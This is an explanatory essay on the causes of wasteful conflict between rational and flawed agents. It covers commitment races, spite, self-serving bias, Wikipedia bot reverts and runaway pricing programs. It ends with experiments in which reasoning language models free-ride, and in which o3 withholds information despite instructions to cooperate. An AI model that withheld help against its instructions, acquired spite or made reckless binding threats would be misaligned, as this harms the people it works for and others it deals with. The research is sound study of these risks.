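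The thing in dispute may itself be a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland, which refused partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. The two countries went to war, though both wanted to avoid it. AI agents might have similar disputes over computing power, since an agent that gives some up could be weaker in the next negotiation.

Commitment problems also explain most of the difficulty with stakes that can't be divided. Fearon points out that parties can usually trade other things, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid wars. But in Clifton's example, two countries that both claim a holy site draw lots for it, and the loser has no reason to concede unless something binds it to the result. In the prize example, if A loses a lottery for the whole prize,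 it gets nothing by conceding, while a fight is still worth 50 to it.

### A list of every cause

Clifton builds on Fearon's account to list how agents that maximise expected value could end up in wasteful conflict, and considers the main list exhaustive apart from a few implausible edge cases. The full list, which includes those cases, has two groups. In the first, the conflict is a Nash equilibrium, so the agents know each other's strategies, though they may not know each other's private information, and each responds as well as it can. In the second, at least one agent is unsure of the other's strategy or misjudges it.

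| Cause | Example | Do the agents know each other's strategies? |
|---|---|---|
| Private information that an agent cannot or will not disclose | A demands 95 from a low-cost B | Yes |
| Inability to commit to cooperation | A attacks before B grows stronger | Yes |
| Indivisible stakes and no means of randomising | Two countries claim one holy site and cannot draw lots | Yes |
| Settling on a bad equilibrium when a better one exists | Two hunters could catch a stag together, but each hunts hares because it expects the other to | Yes |
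| Miscoordination | Both agents hold firm in Chicken | No |
| Fear of agents that punish cooperation | An agent submits a program that never cooperates, in case its counterpart punishes conditional cooperators | No |

The argument that the list is complete uses results about conditional commitments. Kalai and colleagues showed that agents with no secrets have an efficient equilibrium if they can make such commitments and randomise together. If every equilibrium is inefficient, they must lack one of these abilities. Agents with secrets can restore an efficient equilibrium through conditional disclosure, so if none exists, something must be preventing that disclosure. In the remaining cases, an efficient equilibrium exists but the agents fail to reach it, because they either settle on a worse one or misjudge each other.

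Clifton describes the argument as informal. The list is complete partly because the last group covers whatever the others leave out, and it doesn't indicate how common each cause is. But Clifton considers the hunters' mistake unlikely and the fear of being punished for cooperating implausible, which leaves private information, commitment and miscoordination as the main causes.

In *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, DiGiovanni and Clifton conclude from the same results that conditional commitment and disclosure "help, but aren't sufficient", because agents can still miscoordinate. This can happen even when the agents want the same outcome, as when two people hope to meet in New York but have not arranged where. Coordination is harder in games such as Chicken, where each agent prefers a different outcome.

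### Racing to commit

In the Chicken example, an agent gets 16 more when it holds firm and the other gives way than when the roles are reversed. Suppose A can bind itself to hold firm, and B sees this before choosing. B would get 32 by giving way and 30 by fighting, so it gives way. Each agent would therefore like to bind itself first. If both bind themselves without knowing the other has done so, they will fight.

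*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) generalises this example to agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in. They are also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they care enough about their reputation. When two of them meet, whichever commits first can largely control what the other does.

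An agent commits first, in the relevant sense, if the other learns of its commitment before making its own, even if that commitment does not come earlier in time. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before learning much about the other, and possibly before thinking much about bargaining.

One objection is that intelligent agents would see the disaster coming and choose more sensible commitments. Kokotajlo replies that these agents want to think for longer so that they commit wisely, but also want to commit quickly so that others have to adapt to them. All of them would benefit if everyone waited, but each gains by committing early, so their commitments may be less wise than their intelligence would suggest.

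He gives an example in which neither side is trying to bully the other. Two artificial general intelligences each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. They later discover that their standards of fairness differ. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

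The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can differ. Suppose that A and B have 100 units of computing power to share, get nothing without a deal, and value each unit equally, except that B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, which maximizes the product of their gains. A could gain at most 100 and B at most 50, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of its maximum, or about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A insists on 67 and B insists on 50, their demands add up to 117 units, and each regards the other as a bully it has committed to resist.

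Better commitment technology does not remove this problem, because the problem comes from the agents' ability to keep their commitments. People find it hard to bind themselves for life, but a program might do it by changing its own code. Kokotajlo describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and asks us to imagine what would have happened if she could have made the threat binding. Clifton adds that a partial improvement in commitment technology could be harmful even where a perfect one would help. For example, if commitments became more credible, agents might make threats more often, and the losses from the threats they carried out could outweigh the benefits.

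Yudkowsky's randomised refusal would still destroy value here, since both agents are sincere about what is fair. Conditional commitments might reduce the losses. Clifton suggests that agents could adopt a series of them, so that if their first demands clash, they move on to another bargaining procedure, and then to another if that fails. This would work only if their procedures were compatible at some level.

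The case for commitment races is theoretical. Kokotajlo describes his claims as weakly held, and he does not think disastrous commitments are the default outcome. He argues only that the stakes justify giving much more thought to preventing them.

### Would cleverer agents work this out?

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) challenges several optimistic arguments, such as the claim that any agent capable of doing serious damage would also be capable of solving the problem of wasteful conflict. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but finds these arguments for that view unconvincing and overconfident.

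In discussion with optimists, he has argued that skill at other problems may not carry over to commitment problems. An agent could be excellent at science, engineering or ordinary teamwork without having thought much about when to bind itself against a rival. Commitment problems are subtle and may be unlike anything the agent met in training. Trial and error is also a poor way to learn about them, because a single commitment can be irreversible. People might make matters worse by building bad commitments into early systems before anyone understands the danger.

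DiGiovanni also doubts that there is a single correct decision theory on which all capable agents will converge. This is a serious worry because, in the Chicken example, holding firm may be B's better policy even though it is the worse act once A has bound itself to hold firm. At that point, B gets 32 by giving way and only 30 by holding firm. But if A can predict before it commits that B will hold firm whatever A does, A does best to give way, and B gets 48.

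Two very intelligent agents could understand all of this and still disagree about whether to judge acts or policies. More intelligence would help each agent apply its own standard, but would not necessarily lead them to the same one. As an optimist can point out, agents have a strong incentive to find a shared standard, but each also has an incentive to favour the standard that gives it more.

### What the stronger definition of rationality removes

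In many of these examples, agents lack abilities that sufficiently rational agents have, including the ability to make binding commitments. That ability solves the commitment problems almost immediately. If B can bind itself to offer A 60 next year, A has no reason to attack now. Agents that can bind themselves not to strike first can share the prize in peace, and they can settle a dispute over something indivisible with a binding lottery.

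Private information is harder to deal with. When A demands 95 or 70, a low-cost B ends up with 30 either way, so it gains nothing by proving its cost and would not bother if the proof took any effort. Suppose A promises in advance to split the prize 60 to 40 with any B that proves its cost is low, and to demand 95 from any B that does not. A low-cost B then gets 40 instead of 30. A averages 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 60 = 81 instead of 77, and they never fight. Both sides gain, so rational agents would want to make this promise if they could.

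B may still be unable to prove its cost. Clifton points out that a very complex agent's willingness to fight might depend on too many things to summarise. The other side might be able to discover it only by running expensive simulations of what the agent would do in different situations, and might be unable to check that it was simulating the real agent. Greater intelligence may not help much, since more intelligent agents are likely to have more complex rivals to check.

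Miscoordination is the hardest problem to solve, because an agent that can bind itself and prove things may still not know which demand to make. The optimists' definition has to rely on correct reasoning about others, which isn't enough in Chicken because the game has two equilibria and correct reasoning is consistent with both. If A and B both expect A to hold firm and B to give way, they are right, as they are if they both expect the opposite. The agents need something else to lead them to the same expectation.

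The agents sharing computing power have the same difficulty. Even if they met before committing to anything and knew everything about each other's reasoning, including which standard of fairness each prefers, they would still have to choose between 50 units for A and 67. They could compromise, but many compromises are possible and each agent will prefer a different one. Copies of a single system might well start with the same rule for choosing, but agents from rival developers would be less likely to share one unless their designers had agreed on it beforehand.

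## The view that flawed agents cause conflict that rational agents would avoid

The agents in Fearon's models fight without making mistakes, but psychologists and economists who study failed negotiations have often found that the negotiators did make mistakes. Some common mistakes can prevent a deal that both sides would have welcomed. A third view is therefore that flaws in agents' beliefs, goals or decision procedures cause much wasteful conflict.

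A flawed agent's involvement in a fight does not prove that its flaw caused the fight. In the earlier two-year example, A attacks before B grows stronger. If A also believes its chance of winning is 0.7 when it is really 0.6, it expects 130 from war. With an accurate estimate, A would expect 110 but would still attack, because waiting is worth at most 100. A fair test of whether the flaw caused the fight is whether the fight would still happen if a sound agent with the same information and the same ability to make promises replaced the flawed one.

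### Overconfidence

In the prize example, A wins with probability 0.6 and a fight costs each side 10. Suppose A thinks it will win with probability 0.75, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. A expects a fight to be worth 65 and refuses anything less. B expects a fight to be worth 40, so it will let A have at most 60. No division satisfies both, although two accurate agents would have accepted any division that gave A between 50 and 70.

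In general, let *p*<sub>A</sub> be A's estimate of its own chance of winning and *p*<sub>B</sub> be B's estimate of A's chance. A insists on at least *p*<sub>A</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub> of the prize, and B will give A at most *p*<sub>B</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. So a deal is possible only if

*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub> ≤ *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>

Here the estimates differ by 0.25, which is more than the combined costs of 0.2. If A learned its true chance while B stayed at 0.5, the difference would fall to 0.1 and they could settle between 50 and 60. One sound agent can therefore be enough to prevent a fight, at least if it knows what its rival believes.

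Errors make agreement harder when each agent's error favours its own side, as people's errors often do. If the agents share an error and both think A's chance is 0.75, they can still settle anywhere between 65 and 85. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* gives the example of spouses, who overestimate their own share of chores such as cleaning and shopping. Two agents that each claim 60% of the credit for a joint project will likewise struggle to divide the profits.

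### Two readings of the same file

The best-known experiments on this problem use a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. In one version, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (*Creating Convergence*, 1997) assigned 98 business students to play either the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, or the defendant. Both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony and background, and each knew the other had read them.

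The students had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes each side submitted a sealed offer, and if the offers overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. If not, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees and they tried again. If they never settled, the plaintiff received the $30,560 that a judge had awarded after reading the same file. The money was imaginary, but the students' course grades depended on how much of it they kept.

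Before bargaining, each student guessed the judge's award and earned a reward for getting close. Half the pairs also had to write down the weaknesses in their own case first.

| | No list of weaknesses (26 pairs) | List of weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's guess, on average | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that never settled | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal fees, both sides together | $27,308 | $13,478 |

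Private information about the case cannot explain these guesses, because neither side had any. By Harsanyi's standard, rational agents with the same information reach the same probabilities, so the students should have agreed. Random errors would put the plaintiff's guess below the defendant's about as often as above it, which is roughly what happened among pairs who listed their weaknesses. In the other group, the plaintiff made the higher guess in the vast majority of pairs, a pattern psychologists call self-serving bias.

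Such a gap can prevent a deal when it is larger than the legal fees the pair would save by settling. A pair that never settled paid 50,000 dollars in fees between them, 10,000 for each failed round. The guesses were 41,800 dollars apart on average among these pairs, and only 6,562 dollars apart among pairs that settled. If both students believed their guesses and were indifferent to risk, a pair with a gap of 41,800 dollars could find a deal only in the first round, because by the second they had just 40,000 dollars left to save.

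*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes in detail an earlier experiment that tested whether extreme guesses cause people to refuse to settle, or whether stubborn people simply do both. The experiment changed only the order of events. Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the file, and others learned it only after they had read the file and made their guesses. According to Babcock and colleagues, the people who learned their role late showed no self-serving bias and settled more successfully. Both groups had the same file and the same incentives when they bargained, so the difference must have come from reading the file as a partisan.

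Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their role from the start again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller than in the original. A Bayesian analysis, which weighs how well competing explanations fit the data, gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication a success, partly because participants' tendency to weigh legal arguments in their own favour fully accounted for the drop in settlements. The direction of the effect is therefore better supported than its size. The fall from 35% to 4% in the table also rests on only ten failed negotiations.

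Warning people about the bias does not easily remove it. In earlier work by the same group, participants who learned about self-serving bias expected to see it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune. Writing down weaknesses apparently worked because it forced people to look at evidence they would otherwise have discounted. Spamann (2024) found that law students acting as advocates became biased after 40 minutes or less with a case, and that a simple intervention did not remove the bias. The students were arguing for a client rather than for themselves, so the result matters for AI agents that act on somebody's behalf.

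People are also biased about what is fair. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had negotiators bargain under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money, and found that each side's idea of a fair outcome favored that side. In another experiment that Babcock and colleagues describe, people were told that someone who worked seven hours had earned $25, and they decided what someone who worked ten hours should get. They chose $35.24 on average when they had worked the ten hours themselves, but $30.29 when somebody else had.

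Evidence from real negotiations is less clear. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study in which researchers asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other school districts were comparable to their own. The study found a similar bias in judgements of fairness. Autor points out that negotiators might name convenient districts as a tactic, without believing in the comparison. Fearon expects this kind of misrepresentation from rational agents, and it is hard to distinguish from sincere bias in a survey.

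### How spite shrinks the bargaining range

More accurate beliefs do not help if an agent wants its rival to suffer. Clifton uses the term "conflict-prone preferences" for goals that reduce the number of settlements an agent prefers to fighting, and spite is the clearest example.

Suppose A and B both have accurate beliefs, but each values a unit of the other's loss as much as *s* units of its own gain. If a division gives *x* to A and 100 − *x* to B, A values it at *x* − *s*(100 − *x*) and B values it at (100 − *x*) − *sx*. A fight is worth 50 to A and 30 to B in material terms, so A values it at 50 − 30*s* and B values it at 30 − 50*s*.

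- A prefers the division if *x* − *s*(100 − *x*) > 50 − 30*s*, so *x* must be more than (50 + 70*s*)/(1 + *s*).
- B prefers the division if (100 − *x*) − *sx* > 30 − 50*s*, so *x* must be less than (70 + 50*s*)/(1 + *s*).

Subtracting the first limit from the second gives the width of the bargaining range:

20(1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*)

| *s* | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have | Width of the range |
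|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 54 | 66 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 56.7 | 63.3 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The range shrinks for two reasons. Fighting becomes less unpleasant, because the damage to the other side partly makes up for an agent's own losses. Conceding also becomes more painful, because each unit an agent gives up goes to someone it dislikes. At *s* = 1, the agents care only about the difference between their results, so the 10 that each loses by fighting cancels out.

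With *s* at 0.5, two agents who know each other well can still agree on 60 to 40. The risk of conflict grows when they are also uncertain about each other. In the earlier example of a gamble on a weak opponent, B's cost of fighting was either 10 or 35, and A chose between a safe demand of 70 and a risky demand of 95. Suppose B's cost is 35 with probability 0.4.

- A sound A gets 70 from the safe demand and averages 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 50 = 68 from the risky one. It makes the safe demand and there is no fight.
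- A spiteful A with *s* = 0.5 values the safe demand at 70 − 15 = 55. It values the risky one at 0.4 × 92.5 + 0.6 × 35 = 58, so it makes the risky demand and they fight 60% of the time.

Both versions of A have the same beliefs and face the same B, so this comparison isolates the effect of the flaw. The spiteful version takes the risk if it thinks B has more than about a 35% chance of being weak, compared with 44% for a sound agent.

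Spite can also benefit the spiteful agent materially. If only A is spiteful, its minimum rises to 56.7 while B will still concede up to 70. If they settle halfway, A gets 63.3 instead of 60. A spiteful agent may therefore get better terms from non-spiteful rivals who know it is spiteful, provided they still reach a deal.

### How an AI agent might become spiteful

Clifton points out that training could reward a commercial agent for wanting its rivals to suffer losses, even though no developer would deliberately give it that preference. Evolutionary theorists have studied conditions in which natural selection favours spite, or aggression towards outsiders. Clifton argues that selecting whichever agent scores best against its opponents would create a similar pressure.

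Suppose an agent can take an action that lowers its own score by 1 point and its rival's by 3. The action is a mistake if developers reward agents for their own score, but it earns the agent 2 points if they reward the margin between the two scores. An agent that fully adopted the margin as its goal would have *s* = 1 and no reason to settle in the prize example.

Spite is most likely to develop in contests between a few agents, because the pressure toward it weakens as the number of rivals grows. Suppose developers reward each agent in a group of *n* for its score minus the group's average. An agent's own score makes up 1/*n* of that average, so gaining a point raises its reward by 1 − 1/*n*, while taking a point from one rival raises it by 1/*n*. Dividing the second increase by the first gives *s* = 1/(*n* − 1). With two agents *s* is 1, and with eleven it is 0.1, which would leave a bargaining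 range of 16.4.

Such a goal does no harm in chess, because one player's loss is always the other's gain. It would do harm if the agent kept it when later dealing with others in situations where both could benefit. Clifton argues by analogy with evolution and leaves open how often trained agents would carry the goal over.

An agent might also acquire bad goals by learning from people. Negotiators often make what psychologists call the fixed-pie error, assuming that whatever is good for the other side must be bad for them. For example, a buyer might turn down an early delivery date because the seller seems keen on it, although early delivery would suit them both. Clifton warns that an AI agent learning the buyer's goals from this behaviour could mistake the error for spite.

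If the agent learns that the buyer wants the seller to do badly, it turns the buyer's false belief into a goal. The buyer would accept early delivery on realising that it helps them both, but the agent might understand this and still refuse. Self-serving bias could spread in a similar way. An agent that learned to estimate what lawsuits are worth from the guesses of the plaintiffs in Babcock's experiment would learn to expect too much.

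A tester could measure spite by letting an agent pay 1 to destroy some of its rival's money. An agent with *s* = 0.5 should pay whenever the rival would lose more than 2, and a sound agent should never pay. Spite is harder to identify in ordinary behaviour. Some language models have withheld help they could have given at no loss to themselves, but this could reflect either spite or mistaking the task for a competition. Testers can separate these explanations by checking whether the model can correctly state what each choice would earn for both sides.

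### Gamblers and agents that never forgive

An appetite for risk also shrinks the bargaining range. In the prize example, a fight is worth 50 to A and 30 to B on average. Suppose both like gambling so much that A would give up the fight only for a guaranteed 65, and B only for a guaranteed 45. These add up to 110, which is more than the prize is worth, so no division satisfies both.

Even so, the two gamblers have no good reason to fight. They could hold a lottery that gives the whole prize to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4. The odds are the same as in the fight, but the winner gets 100 instead of 90 and the loser gets 0 instead of −10. Both should prefer the lottery, if they can bind the loser to accept the result. So a taste for risk rules out the ordinary settlements but not this lottery, and a sound negotiator with the same taste would look for it.

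An unforgiving agent causes a different problem, because it would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept any settlement except the one it prefers. In the earlier example, two agents share 100 units of computing power, and A thinks its fair share is 67 while B thinks its own is 50. If both are unforgiving, they behave like agents in a commitment race that have locked in incompatible demands. But nobody chose to commit, so advice about when to commit would not help them. An agent that only wanted as much computing power as possible would give way once the punishment made it lose more than the disputed 17 units.

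Clifton thinks an agent is unlikely to be so spiteful or unforgiving that it would lose nothing from conflict. Milder spite or unforgivingness is more plausible, and can still make the other causes of conflict more dangerous.

### Programs that undo each other's work

An agent with harmless goals can still get into a fight because of the rule it follows. Wikipedia's editing bots may provide many examples. Volunteers run these programs to fix links, check spelling and undo vandalism, and every bot is meant to improve the encyclopedia.

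In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) counted how often bots reverted each other's edits (restored an earlier version of the page) on 13 language editions of Wikipedia between 2001 and 2010. On the English edition, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the ten years, while the average for humans was 3. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years. However, bots make far more edits than people, and reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits.

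Most of these reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest that the editions had slightly different naming rules and that the bots' owners had no formal way to coordinate. Suppose one bot changes a link to the title that French rules require, and another changes it back to fit German rules. Each bot treats the other's edit as a new mistake every time it returns to the page. A more capable agent with the same assignment would notice that its correction kept disappearing and try to find out why.

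Other Wikipedia researchers doubted that most of this was fighting. The Signpost (2017), a newspaper about Wikipedia, described a typical case. In 2006 a human editor renamed the article on Mohammad Beheshti, and a bot updated a page that forwarded readers to it. Two years later another person changed the name back, and a second bot updated the forwarding page. In the data this looks like one bot undoing another's work, but both updates were correct when they were made.

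In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) then repeated the analysis with a new dataset. They collected 924,945 cases of one bot reverting another in seven language editions up to the end of 2016. In articles, half of these reverts came more than 62 days after the original edit, and in only a handful of cases did two bots revert each other more than twice on the same article. They also read the records behind many of the reverts and talked to people involved.

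Geiger and Halfaker concluded that the supposed conflicts between Wikipedia's bots were overwhelmingly routine and often collaborative work. One of their examples looks like the worst bot fight in Wikipedia's history. In March 2013, a program called Addbot removed 146,614 contributions that other bots had made to the English edition. These were links between language editions, which had become redundant because Wikipedia had moved them to a central database. Addbot's owner had applied for permission beforehand, and a committee that reviews bots had approved the task.

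Geiger and Halfaker's data cover six more years than the original study, and the removal of redundant links from 2013 onwards may account for some of the long delays. On the English Wikipedia, the median delay was 26 days in 2008 and 299 days in 2016. But even 26 days is slow for a fight, and the rarity of repeated exchanges is harder to explain this way. Geiger and Halfaker found some real conflicts between bots, but these make up a small part of what the first study counted, so the Wikipedia case is weak evidence that simple agents with good intentions often fight.

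Two pricing programs failed more clearly. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were offering new copies of a textbook about flies, *The Making of a Fly*, at enormous prices. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's program set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, a price of $100 would pass $23 million after 52 rounds. The more expensive copy reached more than $23 million before somebody intervened.

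Each rule makes sense against a competitor with a steady price, but together they priced both sellers out of the market. A sound agent in either position would have noticed that no customer would pay a million dollars for the book and stopped following its rival's price. A fixed upper limit would have been enough, so the agent would not have needed to be especially clever or to trust the other program.

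### Waste for the agents and waste for their owners

The examples differ in who has reason to regret the conflict. The table compares the agents' own preferences with those of principals who care only about their share of the prize.

| Case | Wasteful by the agents' own standards? | Wasteful by their principals' standards? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are both overconfident | Yes | Yes |
| Both are spiteful, with *s* = 0.5 | Yes, but by half as much | Yes |
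| Both are spiteful, with *s* = 1 | No | Yes |
| Both enjoy gambling | Yes, because a lottery would be better | Yes |
| Both are unforgiving and want different settlements | No | Yes |
| Two editing bots or pricing programs follow clashing rules | The programs have no preferences of their own | Yes |

The overconfident agents differ from the agents that do not regret fighting, because their fight was a waste even by their own mistaken beliefs. Each expected more from a fight than the other would offer, but both would have preferred a simulated war that used few resources.

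For the agents with *s* = 0.5, the 60 to 40 split is better than a fight by 5 units each, while their principals would value the difference at 10 units each. As *s* approaches 1, the agents' reason to avoid a fight disappears, but their principals' losses from one stay the same. The agents would then have no wish to make peace, even if they had perfect commitment devices and complete knowledge of each other.

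### Flaws that prevent fights

Replacing a flawed agent with a sound one can also cause a fight. Suppose B's cost of fighting is high with probability 0.6, as in the original version of the gamble. If A is rational, it demands 95, and they fight 40% of the time. If A instead follows a crude rule and always proposes a 60 to 40 split, B accepts whether its cost is high or low. They never fight, but A gets 60 instead of an average of 77.

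False beliefs and odd goals can also make a deal easier to find. If B wrongly thinks that A's chance of winning is 0.8, B will concede up to 90. If A and B each value the other's gains at half their own, then *s* is −0.5 and the bargaining range is 60 wide instead of 20. The view is therefore too broad if it means that flaws in general cause conflict. It holds for flaws that narrow the bargaining range, such as overconfidence in one's own side and pleasure in the other's losses. The negotiation experiments suggest that people's errors tend to be of this kind, and agents trained on human behaviour could learn to make them too.

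### Compatibility with the claim about ideal agents

The view that flawed agents cause avoidable conflict is about the agents that people actually build, so it is compatible with the claim that sufficiently rational agents would not fight. If that claim is true, every wasteful conflict must involve at least one agent that is not sufficiently rational.

An agent can lack a useful ability without being flawed in the sense used here. Suppose B would lose little in a fight but cannot prove it. B has made no error and has no strange goals, so better judgement would not prevent the fight. An overconfident B, by contrast, may turn down a good offer even if it has every means of proof.

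## Does better reasoning make AI agents more cooperative?

If agents fight because they make mistakes or overlook good deals, agents that reason better should fight less. People who think sufficiently rational agents avoid wasteful conflict would therefore expect AI systems to cooperate more as they become more capable. No current system has all the abilities of their ideal agent, but researchers can already test whether stronger language models cooperate more than weaker ones.

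Other researchers expect better reasoning to make AI agents less cooperative. They think language models learn cooperative habits from people, and that a model may drop those habits if it reasons about what it stands to gain.

### Giving and greed

This second view came from an experiment on people. In 2012 the psychologist David Rand and two colleagues reported that people who decided quickly whether to contribute to a shared fund were more likely to contribute than those who took longer. They concluded that people may cooperate by intuition, and that reflection can lead them to suppress the impulse. Researchers still debate this interpretation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) asked whether AI follows the same pattern.

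In the main game, four players each start with 100 points, which they either keep or put into a common fund. The experimenters double the fund and divide it equally among the four. A player's 100-point contribution becomes 200 points, but the player gets only 50 of them back, so each player does better by keeping the original 100. Yet each player ends up with 200 points if everyone contributes, compared with 100 if nobody does. Economists call this a public goods game, and it works like a Prisoner's Dilemma with more players.

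OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. It contributed much less often when Li and Shirado made it write out a chain of reasoning first, and in only 33% of trials when the chain had 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut the rate by more than half.

They then compared ordinary models with "reasoning models", which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows how many times each model cooperated in 100 trials.

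| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek: V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the drop varied greatly. The Anthropic pair is the cleanest comparison because it is a single model with extended thinking switched off and on. Its cooperation fell only slightly, so reasoning was not enough to cause much defection. Reasoning was not necessary for defection either, since DeepSeek's V3 hardly cooperated even without extended reasoning.

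Li and Shirado also had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups with only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while groups with only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

Li and Shirado tentatively suggest that the spontaneous giving comes from training on human feedback, which favours cooperative answers. The greed may come from reasoning techniques that researchers first developed to beat experts at games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. A model trained with these techniques might treat situations where everyone can gain in the same way. The poker explanation is speculative, and developers also train reasoning models heavily on mathematics and programming, which have no opponents. Li and Shirado point out that an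 AI system could also see the quick gain from free-riding first and choose to cooperate after more thought, so they do not claim that reasoning must make AI selfish.

### Paying to enforce cooperation

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would pay to keep others cooperating. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and chose how much to contribute to it. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared the result among its members. Members of one group also got another 20 tokens to spend on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave another member one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three away. The other group had no rewards or punishments.

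If all seven agents joined the first group and contributed everything, each would earn 52 tokens a round. If they joined it and contributed nothing, each would earn 40.

The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens a round on average, and none gave 5 or fewer in any round. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average, slightly more than the 18.3 tokens that human participants gave in an earlier experiment. The reasoning models averaged between 5.4 and 12.6. OpenAI's o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time, and once wrote that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff".

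Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report one result that fits poorly with their paper's title. They ran OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, and its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. Its earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round to 37.0, possibly because it also punished more relative to how much it rewarded, and each token spent on punishment destroys four in total. The figures for the highest setting come from a single run, in which 30% of contributions were 5 tokens or fewer.

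### Whether free-riding is a failure of reasoning

A defender of the optimistic view can reply that these models reasoned correctly. In a one-shot public goods game, an agent trying only to maximize its own points should keep them, just as Bill should keep his cap. The models also couldn't use the remedies optimists propose, such as reading each other's code and making conditional commitments. On this reading, the models had selfish goals, and better reasoning only made them better at pursuing those goals.

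This reply is right about the one-shot games, but it doesn't explain where the selfish goal came from. Both teams gave the models the rules and asked for a decision without telling them to maximise their own points, so the models had to supply a goal themselves. In one trial that Li and Shirado describe, the last of GPT-4o's five reasoning steps was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the prompt had not told it to. Writing out its reasoning seems to have affected the model's goal as well as how carefully it pursued that goal. If so, a designer could be wrong to assume that an agent will stay cooperative as it gets better at reasoning.

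The reply is also weaker for repeated games. Li and Shirado did not tell the models how many rounds they would play, and groups of o1 earned less than a fifth as much as groups of GPT-4o. A far-sighted selfish agent would have had some reason to start by cooperating and see whether the others followed. This criticism applies less to o1-mini, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the agents' labels every round, so no agent could build a reputation.

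### A test in which helping is free

An experiment can avoid the argument about selfishness by giving agents an explicit shared goal and letting them help each other without giving anything up. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) did this with ten copies of one model working in an imaginary company for 20 rounds.

The company has 100 pieces of information, which the experimenters divide among the agents at the start. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists which agents hold each piece. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, as many times as it likes. Sending a piece costs nothing, and the sender keeps a copy. A finished task earns 10,000 dollars for the agent that submits it, but the instructions tell every agent to maximise the revenue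 of the whole system and to cooperate with the others.

An agent's best policy is simply to request everything it lacks, send whatever others request and submit each task as soon as it can. A task then takes two rounds, one to request and receive the pieces and another to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. Agents that Yadav and colleagues programmed to follow this policy averaged 204 tasks, which serves as the ceiling. The average was slightly above 200 because agents gradually built up copies of pieces they would need later.

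Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, completing 161 tasks, or 79% of the ceiling. OpenAI's o3-mini completed 103, or 50%. The more capable o3 completed only 34, or 17%.

This is a cleaner test than a public goods game because withholding information earned the agent nothing and went against its instructions. A purely selfish agent would have been indifferent between sending a piece and keeping it, and an obedient agent would always have sent it. An agent that withheld information must have wanted the others to do badly, misunderstood the situation or failed to keep up with the requests.

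Across the eight models, Yadav and colleagues found almost no relationship between the number of completed tasks and general capability, measured by people's ratings of the models on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site. The correlation was 0.16, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. With only eight models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The result shows that a capable model can cooperate badly, but not that capability makes no difference on average.

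### Unwilling or unable

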